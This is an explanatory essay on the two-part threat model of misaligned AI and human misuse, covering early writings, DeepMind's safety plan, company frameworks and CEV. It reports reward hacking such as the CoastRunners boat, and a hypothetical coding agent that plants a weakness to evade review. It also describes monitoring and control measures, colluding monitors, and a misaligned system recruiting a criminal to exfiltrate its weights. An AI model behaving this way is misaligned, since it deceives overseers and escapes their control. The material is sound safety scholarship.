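# Misaligned AI and human misuse: the two-part threat model of early AI safety and its critics

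## What the two-part threat model is and where it came from

A threat model describes what could go wrong, who or what would cause it, and how. Planners use one to decide which defences to build. A bank that fears theft by its own clerks, for example, audits its books. People who began to plan for very capable artificial intelligence in the 2000s and 2010s often used a model with two threats: AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend, and people using obedient AI systems to do great harm. Many of these planners also assumed that if both were prevented, society could settle its economic and social questions afterwards, perhaps with AI's help.

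### The main terms

The failure on the machine's side is now called misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims, or knowingly takes actions, that its developer did not intend. In a harmless case from 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. They wanted it to win races but rewarded it with the game's points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats, and never finished the race. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016) that its average score was about 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

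Intent alignment is the opposite condition, in which the system tries to do what the people directing it want, whether or not what they want is good. The model includes human misuse as its second part because aligning a system doesn't stop people from using it to do harm. Alignment may even make misuse more dangerous, since a reliable tool is more useful to a criminal than an erratic one.

The second part is misuse, which Anderljung and Hazell (2023) define in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". This excludes accidents and incompetent use. One of their examples is the Chinese government's use of face recognition, voice recognition and predictive policing against the Uyghur population of Xinjiang, a persecution that might amount to crimes against humanity, according to a United Nations report. The software doesn't have to malfunction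 to cause this harm. Anderljung and Hazell concede that "harmful" is a value judgement and that misuse is therefore a political concept, since the officials who run such a system would be unlikely to call it misuse.

An older and broader term for the AI side of the threat model is accident risk, meaning harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. The political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give the typical example of a self-driving car that crashes because it misreads its surroundings. Such an accident need not be a case of misalignment, because the car may have been trying to reach the right address.

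### Bostrom and Yudkowsky on how a superintelligence could go wrong

In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an early version of the two-part model in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The paper is about superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. This definition excludes IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which is good at only one thing, and the scientific community, which is too loosely joined to count as a single intellect.

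Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could quite possibly bring about almost any outcome and defeat any attempt to stop it, so a great deal depends on the goal its builders give it at the start. He also argued that it would keep that goal. An agent weighs its options by its current goals, so an agent whose top goal is X would not rationally turn itself into one that wants Y, because that would make X less likely. Bostrom restricted this argument to systems with a definite, explicit top goal, which humans mostly lack. The argument implies that such a system would stay friendly if it started that way, but would keep a bad goal and resist correction if it started with one.

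He then named two ways builders might fail to give a superintelligence the goal of benefiting humanity. They might choose to make it serve only themselves or some other select group, or a well-meaning team might make a big mistake in designing its goals. He illustrated such a mistake with a machine whose only goal is to manufacture paperclips, and which converts the earth and then parts of space into factories. This example became the best-known image in the field. He thought a subtler mistake could also lead to a world that looks desirable to us now but turns out to irreversibly lack something essential to human flourishing.

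The design mistake is recognisably what people now call misalignment. The other failure matches misuse much less well. Bostrom's wrongdoers are the people who make or commission the system and keep its service for themselves. Later writers would classify that as power concentration, a very small group's lasting control over a country or the world by means of AI. The terrorists and criminals who are prominent in the later literature on misuse hardly appear in the paper, except as people who might abuse advanced nanotechnology, a danger that a superintelligence could help to remove.

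Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, put even less emphasis on ill will in a draft of his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. The final version (Yudkowsky, 2008) appeared in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that few people would deliberately choose to destroy the world, and he worried more about someone who presses a button while confidently believing it does something else.

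He sorted the possible mistakes into two kinds, though he admitted the line between them was fuzzy. Technical failure means that the system does not work the way its builders think it does. For example, programmers might teach a machine to value human happiness by training it to recognise smiling faces. The training may go well for years, as long as the machine can produce smiles only by pleasing people. A far more capable successor might find that tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces satisfy the same test, and fill the galaxy with them. Philosophical failure means that the builders were trying to make the wrong thing, so that even complete success would help nobody. His example was a programmer who builds in a favourite political system, such as communism, sincerely believing that it will make people happy.

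Philosophical failure fits awkwardly into a two-part model because the machine does what its makers intended, so it isn't misaligned, and the makers mean well, so they aren't misusing it. Yudkowsky thought that most such errors were easier to explain to someone with technical knowledge, and in practice the field followed him in treating the problem as mainly technical. This focus also fit his view that AI would probably improve in sharp jumps, so that the first system past some threshold might settle the outcome for everyone. If so, the competence of the team that builds that system matters far more than the intentions of later users.

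### Two principal-agent problems

Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), using the principal-agent problem from economics. This problem arises when one person, the principal, hires another, the agent, whose interests differ and who knows things the principal does not. A summary of the relevant chapter, published on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), gives the example of a buyer who pays someone else to find a house. The buyer cannot tell how many houses the agent looked at, and the agent, who will not live in the house, mainly wants the fee.

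Bostrom saw two such problems in an AI project. The first is between the sponsors, perhaps a government or wealthy backers, and the engineers they hire, who may not carry out the sponsors' wishes. He regarded this as an ordinary management problem. The second, which he called the control problem, is between the engineers and the machine. It is new because the agent may become far more capable than the principal, and it has to be solved before that happens. *Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group on the book, lists his two kinds of remedy. Capability control limits what the system can do, for instance by cutting it off from the outside world or setting tripwires that shut it down when it crosses some boundary. Motivation selection tries to give it the right goals.

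Bostrom's two problems only partly match the division between misalignment and misuse. The control problem corresponds closely to misalignment. The sponsor's problem overlaps with misuse only where a developer betrays the sponsor, for example by secretly making the system loyal to himself. It leaves out a stranger who gets hold of the finished system and uses it to design a weapon. It also leaves out the sponsor's own character, because the framework takes the sponsor's wishes as given, so both problems would be solved for a dictator whose engineers and AI system were loyal to him.

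Some readers noticed at the time how little politics there was in this. A political scientist complained in a comment on the reading-group post that the other participants kept writing "we" and "us", as if everyone who built AI would behave in similar and benign ways. The commenter pointed to rogue states, arms races and rival security agencies within a single country, and warned that technically minded people who ignored them were "in danger of spinning fairy tales".

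### A literature for each half

Earlier discussion had mostly concerned a hypothetical superintelligence. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) brought the misalignment half of the threat model into ordinary machine-learning research with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they thought that talk of extreme scenarios tended towards needless speculation. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design of real systems. They grouped five research problems by where the design goes wrong and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

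Two of the problems come from a wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning quickly may knock over a vase in its way, which is a negative side effect. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its cameras, which is reward hacking, the same failure as the boat in the lagoon. A third problem, scalable oversight, arises when the designers know what they want but cannot practically check it often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask about every object. The remaining two problems can occur even when the objective is right. A robot that experiments with mopping techniques may put a wet mop into an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), and habits that were safe in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

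The paper's discussion of side effects shows how hard it is even to keep a robot from breaking a vase. No designer can list everything the robot must not break, so one option is to penalise change in general, by reducing the robot's reward according to how far the room's current state is from its starting state. But this also gives the robot a reason to prevent every other change, including the ones that people in the office make. A better baseline is the state that would have come about if the robot had stood still, though standing still is sometimes destructive, for instance when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. Another proposal is to penalise influence, measured by how much information the robot's possible actions carry about its possible future states. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts for only one bit by that measure, because the robot can only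 press it or not press it. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems on which a graduate student could start running experiments, and offered none of these proposals as a solution.

Two years later, in February 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors from universities, OpenAI and civil-society groups published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the founding document on misuse. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and more common, to allow new kinds of attack, and to make attacks more effective and harder to trace. They sorted the threats into digital, physical and political ones. One of their hypothetical scenarios also features a cleaning robot. A robot of the same make as a government ministry's own cleaning robots slips in among them, sweeps the floor as they do, and explodes when it recognises the finance minister's face. Solving all five of the 2016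 problems would not prevent this attack, because the robot does exactly what the assassin wants.

Both papers deliberately cover only part of a larger subject. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, and then turned to accidents. Brundage and colleagues described mass unemployment and races between developers who cut corners on safety as real and urgent, but beyond their scope. Neither paper presents its own topic, or the two topics together, as a complete list of dangers.

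Splitting AI risks into misuse and accidents had nevertheless become "a prevailing approach in the field" by February 2019, according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who saw it in introductory discussions and in comments by scholars and journalists. People worried about misuse looked for lessons in biotechnology and other fields whose discoveries can be used for both good and harm, while people worried about accidents looked to machine-learning engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised the split, arguing that competition and incentives can cause harm without a culprit or a malfunction.

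### From accident to misalignment

Over the following years, "misalignment" replaced "accident" as the usual name for the AI half of the threat model. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, supplied much of the reasoning in a short 2018 essay, *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*. He called a system aligned when it is trying to do what its operator wants, and said that such a system can still make mistakes, such as misunderstanding an instruction or failing to foresee a side effect. "Accident" had another drawback for people who feared an AI takeover, because it suggests bad luck or a broken part, while they had in mind a system that competently pursues the wrong goal.

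The newer term, "misalignment", is narrower and more exact. Of the five problems of 2016, reward hacking is plainly misalignment, but unsafe exploration and distributional shift mostly are not. The robot with the wet mop is trying to clean the floor, as its owners wish, but does not know about electricity. *The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)*, a survey of AI dangers, accordingly puts accidents in a separate category from misuse and misalignment. In an accident, humans or AI systems cause harm without realising what will follow, despite good intentions and reasonable precautions. The survey compares such accidents to the loss of the spacecraft Mariner 1, which it attributes to a single missing hyphen. It recommends several layers of protection, release in stages, and testing before and after release. These defences come from safety engineering, and none of them depends on finding out what a system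 is aiming at.

So a plan that lists only misalignment and misuse has a gap that the older pair, accident and misuse, did not have. Accident risk included errors by well-aligned systems, which misalignment leaves out. Misuse, as Anderljung and Hazell define it, excludes incompetent users. If a hospital manager in good faith uses a well-aligned system for a task it cannot do, and patients are harmed, the case falls into neither category.

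Some technical researchers broadened their view instead. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants (2024)* traces this change from the 2016 list of accident problems to a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in which alignment is one of four unsolved problems. The others are robustness to attack and to unfamiliar conditions, the monitoring of systems in use, and "systemic safety", which covers the setting where people deploy a system, including its cybersecurity. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited (2024)* matched three of the 2016 problems with real deployments and looked for what the original framework had missed. The 2016 taxonomy sorts failures by where the technical design process went wrong, which leaves little room for the organisations that buy, install and supervise the systems.

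### How far the two threats dominated

People working on early AI safety thought about more than rogue machines and bad actors, though critics sometimes write as if they hadn't. In 2015 Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark published *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which accompanied an open letter that thousands of people signed. The paper's first research topic is AI's economic impact, including forecasts of which jobs machines will take, the effect on inequality, and policies to reduce the harm. Law and ethics come next, before the technical material on verification and control.

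Bostrom himself was soon writing about politics. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn 2020, first version 2016) treats superintelligence as a source of "a host of political challenges and opportunities" and works out which considerations, including a wide sharing of the gains, should carry extra weight in long-term policy. The charter that OpenAI adopted in April 2018 commits the company to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, and expresses concern that a late-stage race between developers would leave no time for precautions. A few months later, Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* listed mass displacement of workers, extreme inequality, stronger totalitarian states and instability between great powers among the dangers that deserved study. Even the stock examples of the time included more than machines with wrong goals.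 The abstract of *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* names the paperclip maker and unemployment caused by robots as two commonly discussed cases that its own list was meant to go beyond.

"Dominated" is therefore too strong for the literature as a whole, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's "a prevailing approach" is about right. Their evidence came from introductions and public commentary, where newcomers learn how to sort the field's problems, and the two-part division does seem to have been common there. The division also shaped what technical researchers worked on, because reward hacking is easier to study in experiments than the distribution of wealth.

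There is a better case for the narrower claim that early planners who considered economics tended to treat it separately from catastrophes. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark put jobs and inequality under short-term priorities. Their long-term priorities, which concern machines more capable than people, are verification, validity, security and control. Dafoe's agenda and the OpenAI charter are exceptions. Dafoe counts entrenched totalitarianism among the extreme risks, and the charter's clause on concentrated power applies to the most advanced systems the company could build.

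## The case for planning around misalignment and misuse

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, recently published a detailed statement of why some planners kept economic questions apart from catastrophes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the laboratory intends to prevent the worst harms from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that performs at least as well as the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper names four areas of risk and sets out plans for two of them, misuse and misalignment.

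### Harms that leave no room for trial and error

For most technologies, Shah and colleagues favour a method they call "observe and mitigate". A company releases a product in stages, watches for harm, and adds stricter safeguards where harm appears. Rules written before anyone knows what will go wrong can do more harm than they prevent. But the method works only if society survives its early mistakes. During the Manhattan Project, scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. They had to rule this out by calculation, because they could not learn from a test that went wrong.

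Shah and colleagues apply the same reasoning to what they call severe harm, meaning incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. They leave the exact threshold for society to decide. Fatal car crashes fall below it, since they already happen regularly, and the permanent destruction of humanity is clearly above it.

Precaution can also misdirect effort, because people who prepare before the evidence is in will sometimes prepare for the wrong thing. Shah and colleagues compromise by addressing dangers from abilities that current methods could foreseeably produce and postponing more speculative ones. This relies on what they call approximate continuity, the assumption that general capabilities will not leap far ahead while computing power and research effort grow only gradually. Yudkowsky had expected sharp jumps, but the case for precaution does not depend on them. Engineers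 might improve a hacking tool gradually over several years, and an attacker might then use it to shut down a country's hospitals overnight.

### Sorting risks by intent

In the DeepMind scheme, misuse is harm that a user knowingly causes against the developer's wishes, and misalignment is harm that the system itself knowingly causes against those wishes. A mistake is harm that follows directly from a system's outputs without the system knowing that it would. Structural risks come from the interactions of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's design would not have prevented them. The four areas can overlap, and Shah and colleagues don't claim that they cover everything.

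"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" groups risks by features such as which actor, if any, has bad intent, rather than by subjects such as cyberattacks or weapons, because the right defence depends on those features. Suppose a city loses its electricity. If a saboteur used an AI system to cause the blackout, the developer should have kept the saboteur from using the system's dangerous abilities. If the system caused the blackout on purpose, restricting access would not have helped, and the developer needed better training or tighter limits on the system itself. If the system failed to detect that a power line needed maintenance, more testing might have been enough. And if rival power companies had all cut maintenance to match one another's prices, no AI developer could have fixed the problem alone.

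"Bad intent" is a loose description of misalignment. Shah and colleagues count a system as knowing something if the cause of the harm lies in the system or its training, where someone could in principle find it. By this test, a lending program that marks down applicants from a minority group is misaligned, even though it has no plan and isn't trying to harm anyone. A chatbot that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral. Misaligned systems therefore include many that nobody would call adversaries. The argument for urgency applies to the smaller group of systems that pursue a long-term goal of their own and hide it from the people in charge.

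Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well on errors by AI. Defences that can withstand a determined attacker should also withstand mistakes. They admit two exceptions, which are that an AI scientist might invent something dangerous without realising it, and that armed forces might put unreliable systems in charge of weapons because their rivals are doing so. They suggest handling such cases by keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions before they take effect, and deploying it in stages. The military exception is awkward for the argument because an army under pressure from a rival is unlikely to keep AI out.

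Proponents of the two-part model leave out structural risks because the category is much bigger, each problem in it tends to need its own approach, and the solutions often require new norms or institutions that an AI company cannot create. They also assume that structural harms develop slowly enough to leave plenty of time, in principle, to counteract them. Critics dispute this assumption.

Developers can do something about the two remaining threats. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of DeepMind's main competitors, makes this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of the dice. In his view, the safeguards that developers build and test largely determine whether a criminal could use a system to make a biological weapon. The risk of losing control likewise depends on careful training, the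 ability to inspect a model's inner workings, and developers' willingness, or legal duty, to withhold a model that shows signs of trouble.

### Misuse: from a capability test to restricted access

A criminal group might want to attack a country's power grid but lack the skill. Under the DeepMind plan, researchers start with threat modelling: they work out who might attempt such an attack and what help they would need. They then set a capability threshold, the point at which access to the AI system would make the group significantly more dangerous than existing tools already do.

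The researchers then test whether the system has reached the threshold. They cannot let it attack a real power grid, so they give it substitute tasks that require similar skills. They also have to try hard to get the system to perform well, because real attackers will, and a poor score proves little if they haven't. Shah and colleagues cite a case in which researchers raised a model's performance on a cybersecurity test by up to 20 times with techniques such as giving it tools and letting it reason step by step. Because developers cannot test constantly, they also leave a safety margin below the threshold.

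If the system is well short of the threshold, the developer can argue that it is safe because it is not capable enough to do the damage. Otherwise the developer needs several layers of protection. It trains the system to refuse harmful requests, monitors for people who try to get round the refusals, and may restrict the dangerous abilities to vetted users, such as security professionals. It also has to guard the system's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because a thief who copies them can often remove the safeguards with a little further training. A "red team" of testers then tries to break the protections. Shah and colleagues recommend giving this team advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the team does.

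OpenAI went through the first steps of this process in 2026 with a model called Astra. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after its latest tests, it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. By 1 September it had run more tests and concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, which calls for stronger safeguards before release. These safeguards include new monitoring, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put its computing overhead at about 20 per cent.

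### Misalignment: training first, then limits

As an example of misalignment, Shah and colleagues imagine a system that writes software and earns a reward each time its code goes into use. The developers want good code, but the system learns the goal of getting its code accepted. For a while the two goals lead to much the same behaviour, except that the system takes shortcuts reviewers are unlikely to notice. As the developers come to trust the system, they give it more permissions and check it less. It can then get more code accepted by planting a weakness that lets it skip the checks.

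This is an example of deceptive alignment, the risk that worries Shah and colleagues most. It requires a flawed reward, a harmful long-term goal that the system learns from that reward, and the ability to plan. They regard flawed rewards as very common and expect planning ability to grow as systems improve. They are least sure about the harmful long-term goal, which this half of the case depends on, and rate that step anywhere from very unlikely to plausible. When they wrote in 2025, they had seen systems learn the wrong goal but had not seen one acquire a long-term goal this way.

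The first line of defence is to train the system properly, which requires someone to judge its work. That is difficult once the system outperforms its judges. Shah and colleagues compare the problem to a person trying to evaluate a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. One of their proposals is to have two copies of a model criticise each other's answers in front of a human judge. If one copy hides a subtle flaw, the other has a reason to point it out. Developers then train the system on these judgements and look for unfamiliar situations in which it might still behave badly.

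In the second line of defence, the developer assumes that the training has failed and treats the system as a company would treat an employee who might be a thief, giving it access only to what it needs and recording what it does. A cheap monitoring program reads everything and passes suspicious cases to a better, more expensive one. The monitors may be AI systems too, so the developer must consider that they could be misaligned and deliberately fail to report bad behaviour. To test the controls, a red team makes the model try to cause harm and checks whether it is caught. Shah and colleagues warn against using a monitor's reports to train the system, since this could teach it to hide bad behaviour rather than avoid it.

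### The same threats in the companies' rules

The leading laboratories now publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the precautions that particular abilities in their most advanced models would require. The current versions use the same division between misalignment and misuse.

The division is most explicit in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, which has one section on misuse and another on misalignment and AI research. The misuse section covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs. In the other section, the first warning level concerns a model that understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Higher levels concern models that greatly speed up AI research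 or could replace any of Google's teams working on more capable AI.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December. Two of its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons, and the higher one if it could stand in for the few experts able to develop new weapons. Another covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, making a later catastrophe irreversibly more likely. Anthropic thinks this danger will first arise inside AI companies, where a system might influence how developers train its successors.

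OpenAI's main internal rules are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it was rewriting in August 2026. In May it had added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, though OpenAI (2026) described the older document as still the foundation of its approach. The newer document covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its definition of severe harm includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, which is far less than harm to humanity as a whole. A company can apply these thresholds much more easily to a cyberattack than to a harm that builds up over a decade.

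All three companies also watch for AI that improves AI. This is not clearly a case of misalignment or misuse, because a model can speed up research without the model or its users being hostile. The companies include it because it could cause every other danger to arrive sooner, before anyone is ready. Google acknowledges that such a model could increase structural risks as well as misuse and misalignment.

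### Are people the only danger?

The companies plan for both threats, but people who discuss AI in public disagree about whether AI systems are dangerous in themselves. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined this disagreement in *Why They Disagree*, which they first circulated in 2025 and revised in September 2026. They studied nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, often with AI researchers and entrepreneurs.

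Two language models separately broke down each guest's views into conclusions and the premises behind them, including premises the guest left unstated. A third model compared the two results and produced the final version. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. The process produced 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

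Of these conclusions, 209 were about existential risk, the danger that humanity will be destroyed or permanently crippled. The models classed 87 as optimistic, 106 as pessimistic and 16 as neutral. Koçak and colleagues then grouped the arguments by the question they address, such as whether the risk comes from human misuse or from AI acting on its own.

Twelve optimistic arguments address human misuse. Eight guests each argued that AI systems are tools with no will of their own, so any danger to civilisation comes from the people who use them. The other four arguments were that the real risks are social and economic harms such as fraud, misinformation and lost jobs. All twelve count as optimistic because the guests doubted that AI itself threatens human survival, even if they worried a great deal about how people would use it.

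The pessimists made 16 arguments on the same question. Seven guests feared that a few organisations or states would use AI to control whole populations, and three feared individuals who want to cause as much harm as possible. Elsewhere in the debate, 12 guests argued that a misaligned superintelligence could wipe out or displace humanity. The pessimists therefore took misuse seriously too, but as an addition to the danger from AI itself.

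These figures describe the arguments of one podcast's guests, so they are weak evidence of how common each view is among experts. Koçak and colleagues also used their own judgement to match the two sides' arguments. But the pattern is useful to planners because it suggests that defences against misuse could win support from both sides, while defences against misaligned AI will seem pointless to anyone who thinks AI is only a tool.

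The study also helps explain why the two sides differ by comparing two computer scientists, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so engineers can add protections as they go, and thinks people could use good AI systems against rogue ones. Yampolskiy believes there is no second chance after an existential catastrophe. Neither thinks human extinction is acceptable. Across all opposing pairs of arguments on existential risk, about 40 per cent of the root disagreements were over causes and 26 per cent over forecasts, compared with 11 per cent over values. People who reject the AI half of the model mostly seem to doubt that the harm would be sudden and irreversible, and the argument for precaution depends on that claim.

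### When the two threats combine

Some dangers involve both a hostile system and a hostile person. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI system that recruits a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the developer's computers. Defences against misuse are designed for a person who tries to exploit the system, but here the system approaches the criminal. Defences against misalignment limit what the system can do from inside the company, but the criminal may be outside it. Shah and colleagues expect that using both sets of defences will still help, and leave measures designed for combined threats to future work.

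Model theft can increase the risk from both misuse and misalignment. Google points out that people who steal a capable model may use it to do harm, but may also run it without adequate oversight, leaving a misaligned model with fewer controls than before. Some precautions therefore address both threats. For example, strong security around the weights makes it harder for people to steal the model and for the model to copy itself elsewhere.

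A person might also plant a harmful goal in a system. If an employee secretly trains a company's AI to sabotage its successors, the system is both a tool of deliberate misuse and misaligned from the company's point of view, because it knowingly does what the company does not want. Anthropic recommends that developers guard against dangerous goals, whether trained in deliberately or by accident. For highly capable systems, it also recommends controls on insiders, including the chief executive, since developers might do harm.

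### The division-of-labour reply

Defenders of the two-part model answer the charge of narrowness by saying that working on one problem does not mean denying the others. Anthropic says that it also considers non-catastrophic risks important, and that its usage rules and research on social impacts deal with other concerns. Shah and colleagues describe their technical plan as "only half of the picture" and call governance equally important, if not more so. They add that better alignment techniques would help people working on structural risks, for example by letting regulators require AI systems to follow standards that are hard to specify exactly.

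This fairly answers the charge that the planners ignore everything else. But it relies on other people to do a lot of work on the problems the planners leave out.

Other AI developers have to take similar precautions, because hackers blocked by one company will switch to another that does not block them. Google accepts that its own measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. When Google decides whether to release a model, its framework also allows it to consider whether a rival has already released an equally capable one with weaker safeguards, because the new release would then add less risk. One company's weak safeguards can therefore lower the standard that another applies to its own releases.

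Anthropic changed its policy because of this problem. It had promised to keep the risks from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did, and to pause if it could not. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but it weakens the claim that a developer can solve misuse and misalignment.

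The reply also depends on governments and other institutions to deal with the dangers that developers leave out. Yet company frameworks have been a basis for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. If lawmakers also take their list of dangers from the companies, they will duplicate the developers' work instead of addressing the remaining dangers.

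## The case for leaving economic and social questions until later

The division-of-labour reply assumes that somebody should be working on economic and social questions now, even if AI companies are not. A bolder argument is that most of this work can wait, because aligned AI will make it much easier. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse set out this argument before disputing it in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They write that people who expect superintelligence commonly believe that either alignment fails and humanity permanently loses power, or it succeeds and people use AI to solve their other problems. They cite essays by Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Beth Barnes as sources for this "all or nothing" outlook.

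### The argument in premises

With misuse added, the argument for waiting runs as follows:

1. People may soon build a superintelligence, and it will be powerful enough to transform every other large problem.
2. If it is misaligned, it will take over, and whatever people have achieved on other problems will cease to matter.
3. If it is aligned, and people keep it from those who would misuse it, it can help solve the other problems better than anyone can today.
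4. The other problems will keep until then, and early work on them would add little to what superintelligence could do.
5. So present effort belongs to preventing misalignment and misuse.

MacAskill and Moorhouse state premises 2 and 3 in terms of alignment alone. Premise 3 has to mention misuse as well, since a dictator could control an aligned superintelligence. Preventing misuse is harder than it sounds because it requires deciding who may control AI, which is already a political question.

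The version they describe draws its conclusion from premises 2 and 3 alone, but it also needs premise 4. A patient who expects a cure next year still needs treatment now if the disease will kill her before then.

Premise 4 is quite plausible for some problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of drug discovery. If AI is about to speed up the search for new medicines dramatically, a chemist searching by hand today makes a difference only until the AI arrives, because its output will then far exceed the chemist's. They reject the conclusion as a general rule because some problems will arrive, and some opportunities will close, before aligned superintelligence can help.

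### Asking a better thinker

The optimistic premise is at least as old as Bostrom's 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI. Bostrom found it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help solve, and gave disease, poverty and environmental destruction as examples. He also thought it would be better than people at ethics and long-term policy, so people could leave many questions to it. If they were unsure how to judge a possible future, they could ask the machine to estimate what they would conclude if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think.

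He limited the claim about ethics to questions that have correct answers which can be found through reasoning and evidence. Many economic disputes only partly concern such questions. A superintelligence could tell landlords and tenants exactly what a rent freeze would do, and they might still disagree because they want different things.

Bostrom also said he would not spend much time on how to divide the gains, because if they are vast enough, even a tiny share would give someone a very long and very good life. It therefore matters more that everybody gets a significant share than how large each share is. But he wanted the builders to make sure from the start that the machine would serve at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures too.

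### Coherent extrapolated volition

A year later, Yudkowsky turned the idea of asking a better thinker into a proposed goal for the machine. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred who must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision without giving him what he wants. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

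Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this to all of humanity. Yudkowsky defines it "in poetic terms" as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had grown up further together. The machine would predict what people would want under those conditions and act only where the predicted wishes agree. The strength and clarity of preferences would count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might cancel a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. The machine would also need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards one particular future. If human wishes were too chaotic to predict, it should stop visibly and safely instead of guessing.

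Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting procedure, whose purpose was "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". It might replace itself with a different kind of AI, or a constitution, or shut itself down. He gave several reasons for leaving so much open:

- The programmers have no special right to choose for everyone.
- They might also be wrong in ways they cannot see, as earlier generations were wrong about slavery.
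- A procedure that takes everyone's wishes into account should give rival groups less reason to fight over the first AI.

Yudkowsky imagined cautious al-Qaeda programmers asking what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew building a superintelligence. They could not tell him to implement the Qur'an, because he would refuse. Yudkowsky thought they would instead advise him to consult what all humanity would wish for if it were wiser, and Yudkowsky took that advice himself.

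In the same essay, Yudkowsky described arguing about what a friendly AI should do as easy, fun and distracting. He thought the designer's intentions would have no effect on the outcome until someone solved the technical problem, so people who debated them were "planning the Victory Party After The Revolution". He still called the choice of goal a life-or-death problem, though not the one on which survival depended, and warned that a project could fail as easily at the last step as at the first.

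CEV puts off more political questions than almost any other proposal, but it still has to settle some in advance, including whose wishes the machine consults first. Yudkowsky conceded that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He chose all the humans now alive and left the question of chimpanzees to a later round. He also refused to start by granting each person's wishes separately, because such a world could not revise its rules for how people affect one another, so any mistake in those rules would last forever.

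He added to the essay that it had become obsolete within two days, though he thought the text was still roughly right. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page, recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident they can align a very advanced AI with complicated goals. The developers of the first powerful systems are unlikely to have that confidence, so CEV is useless as a quick way around politics.

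### Timeless questions and the long reflection

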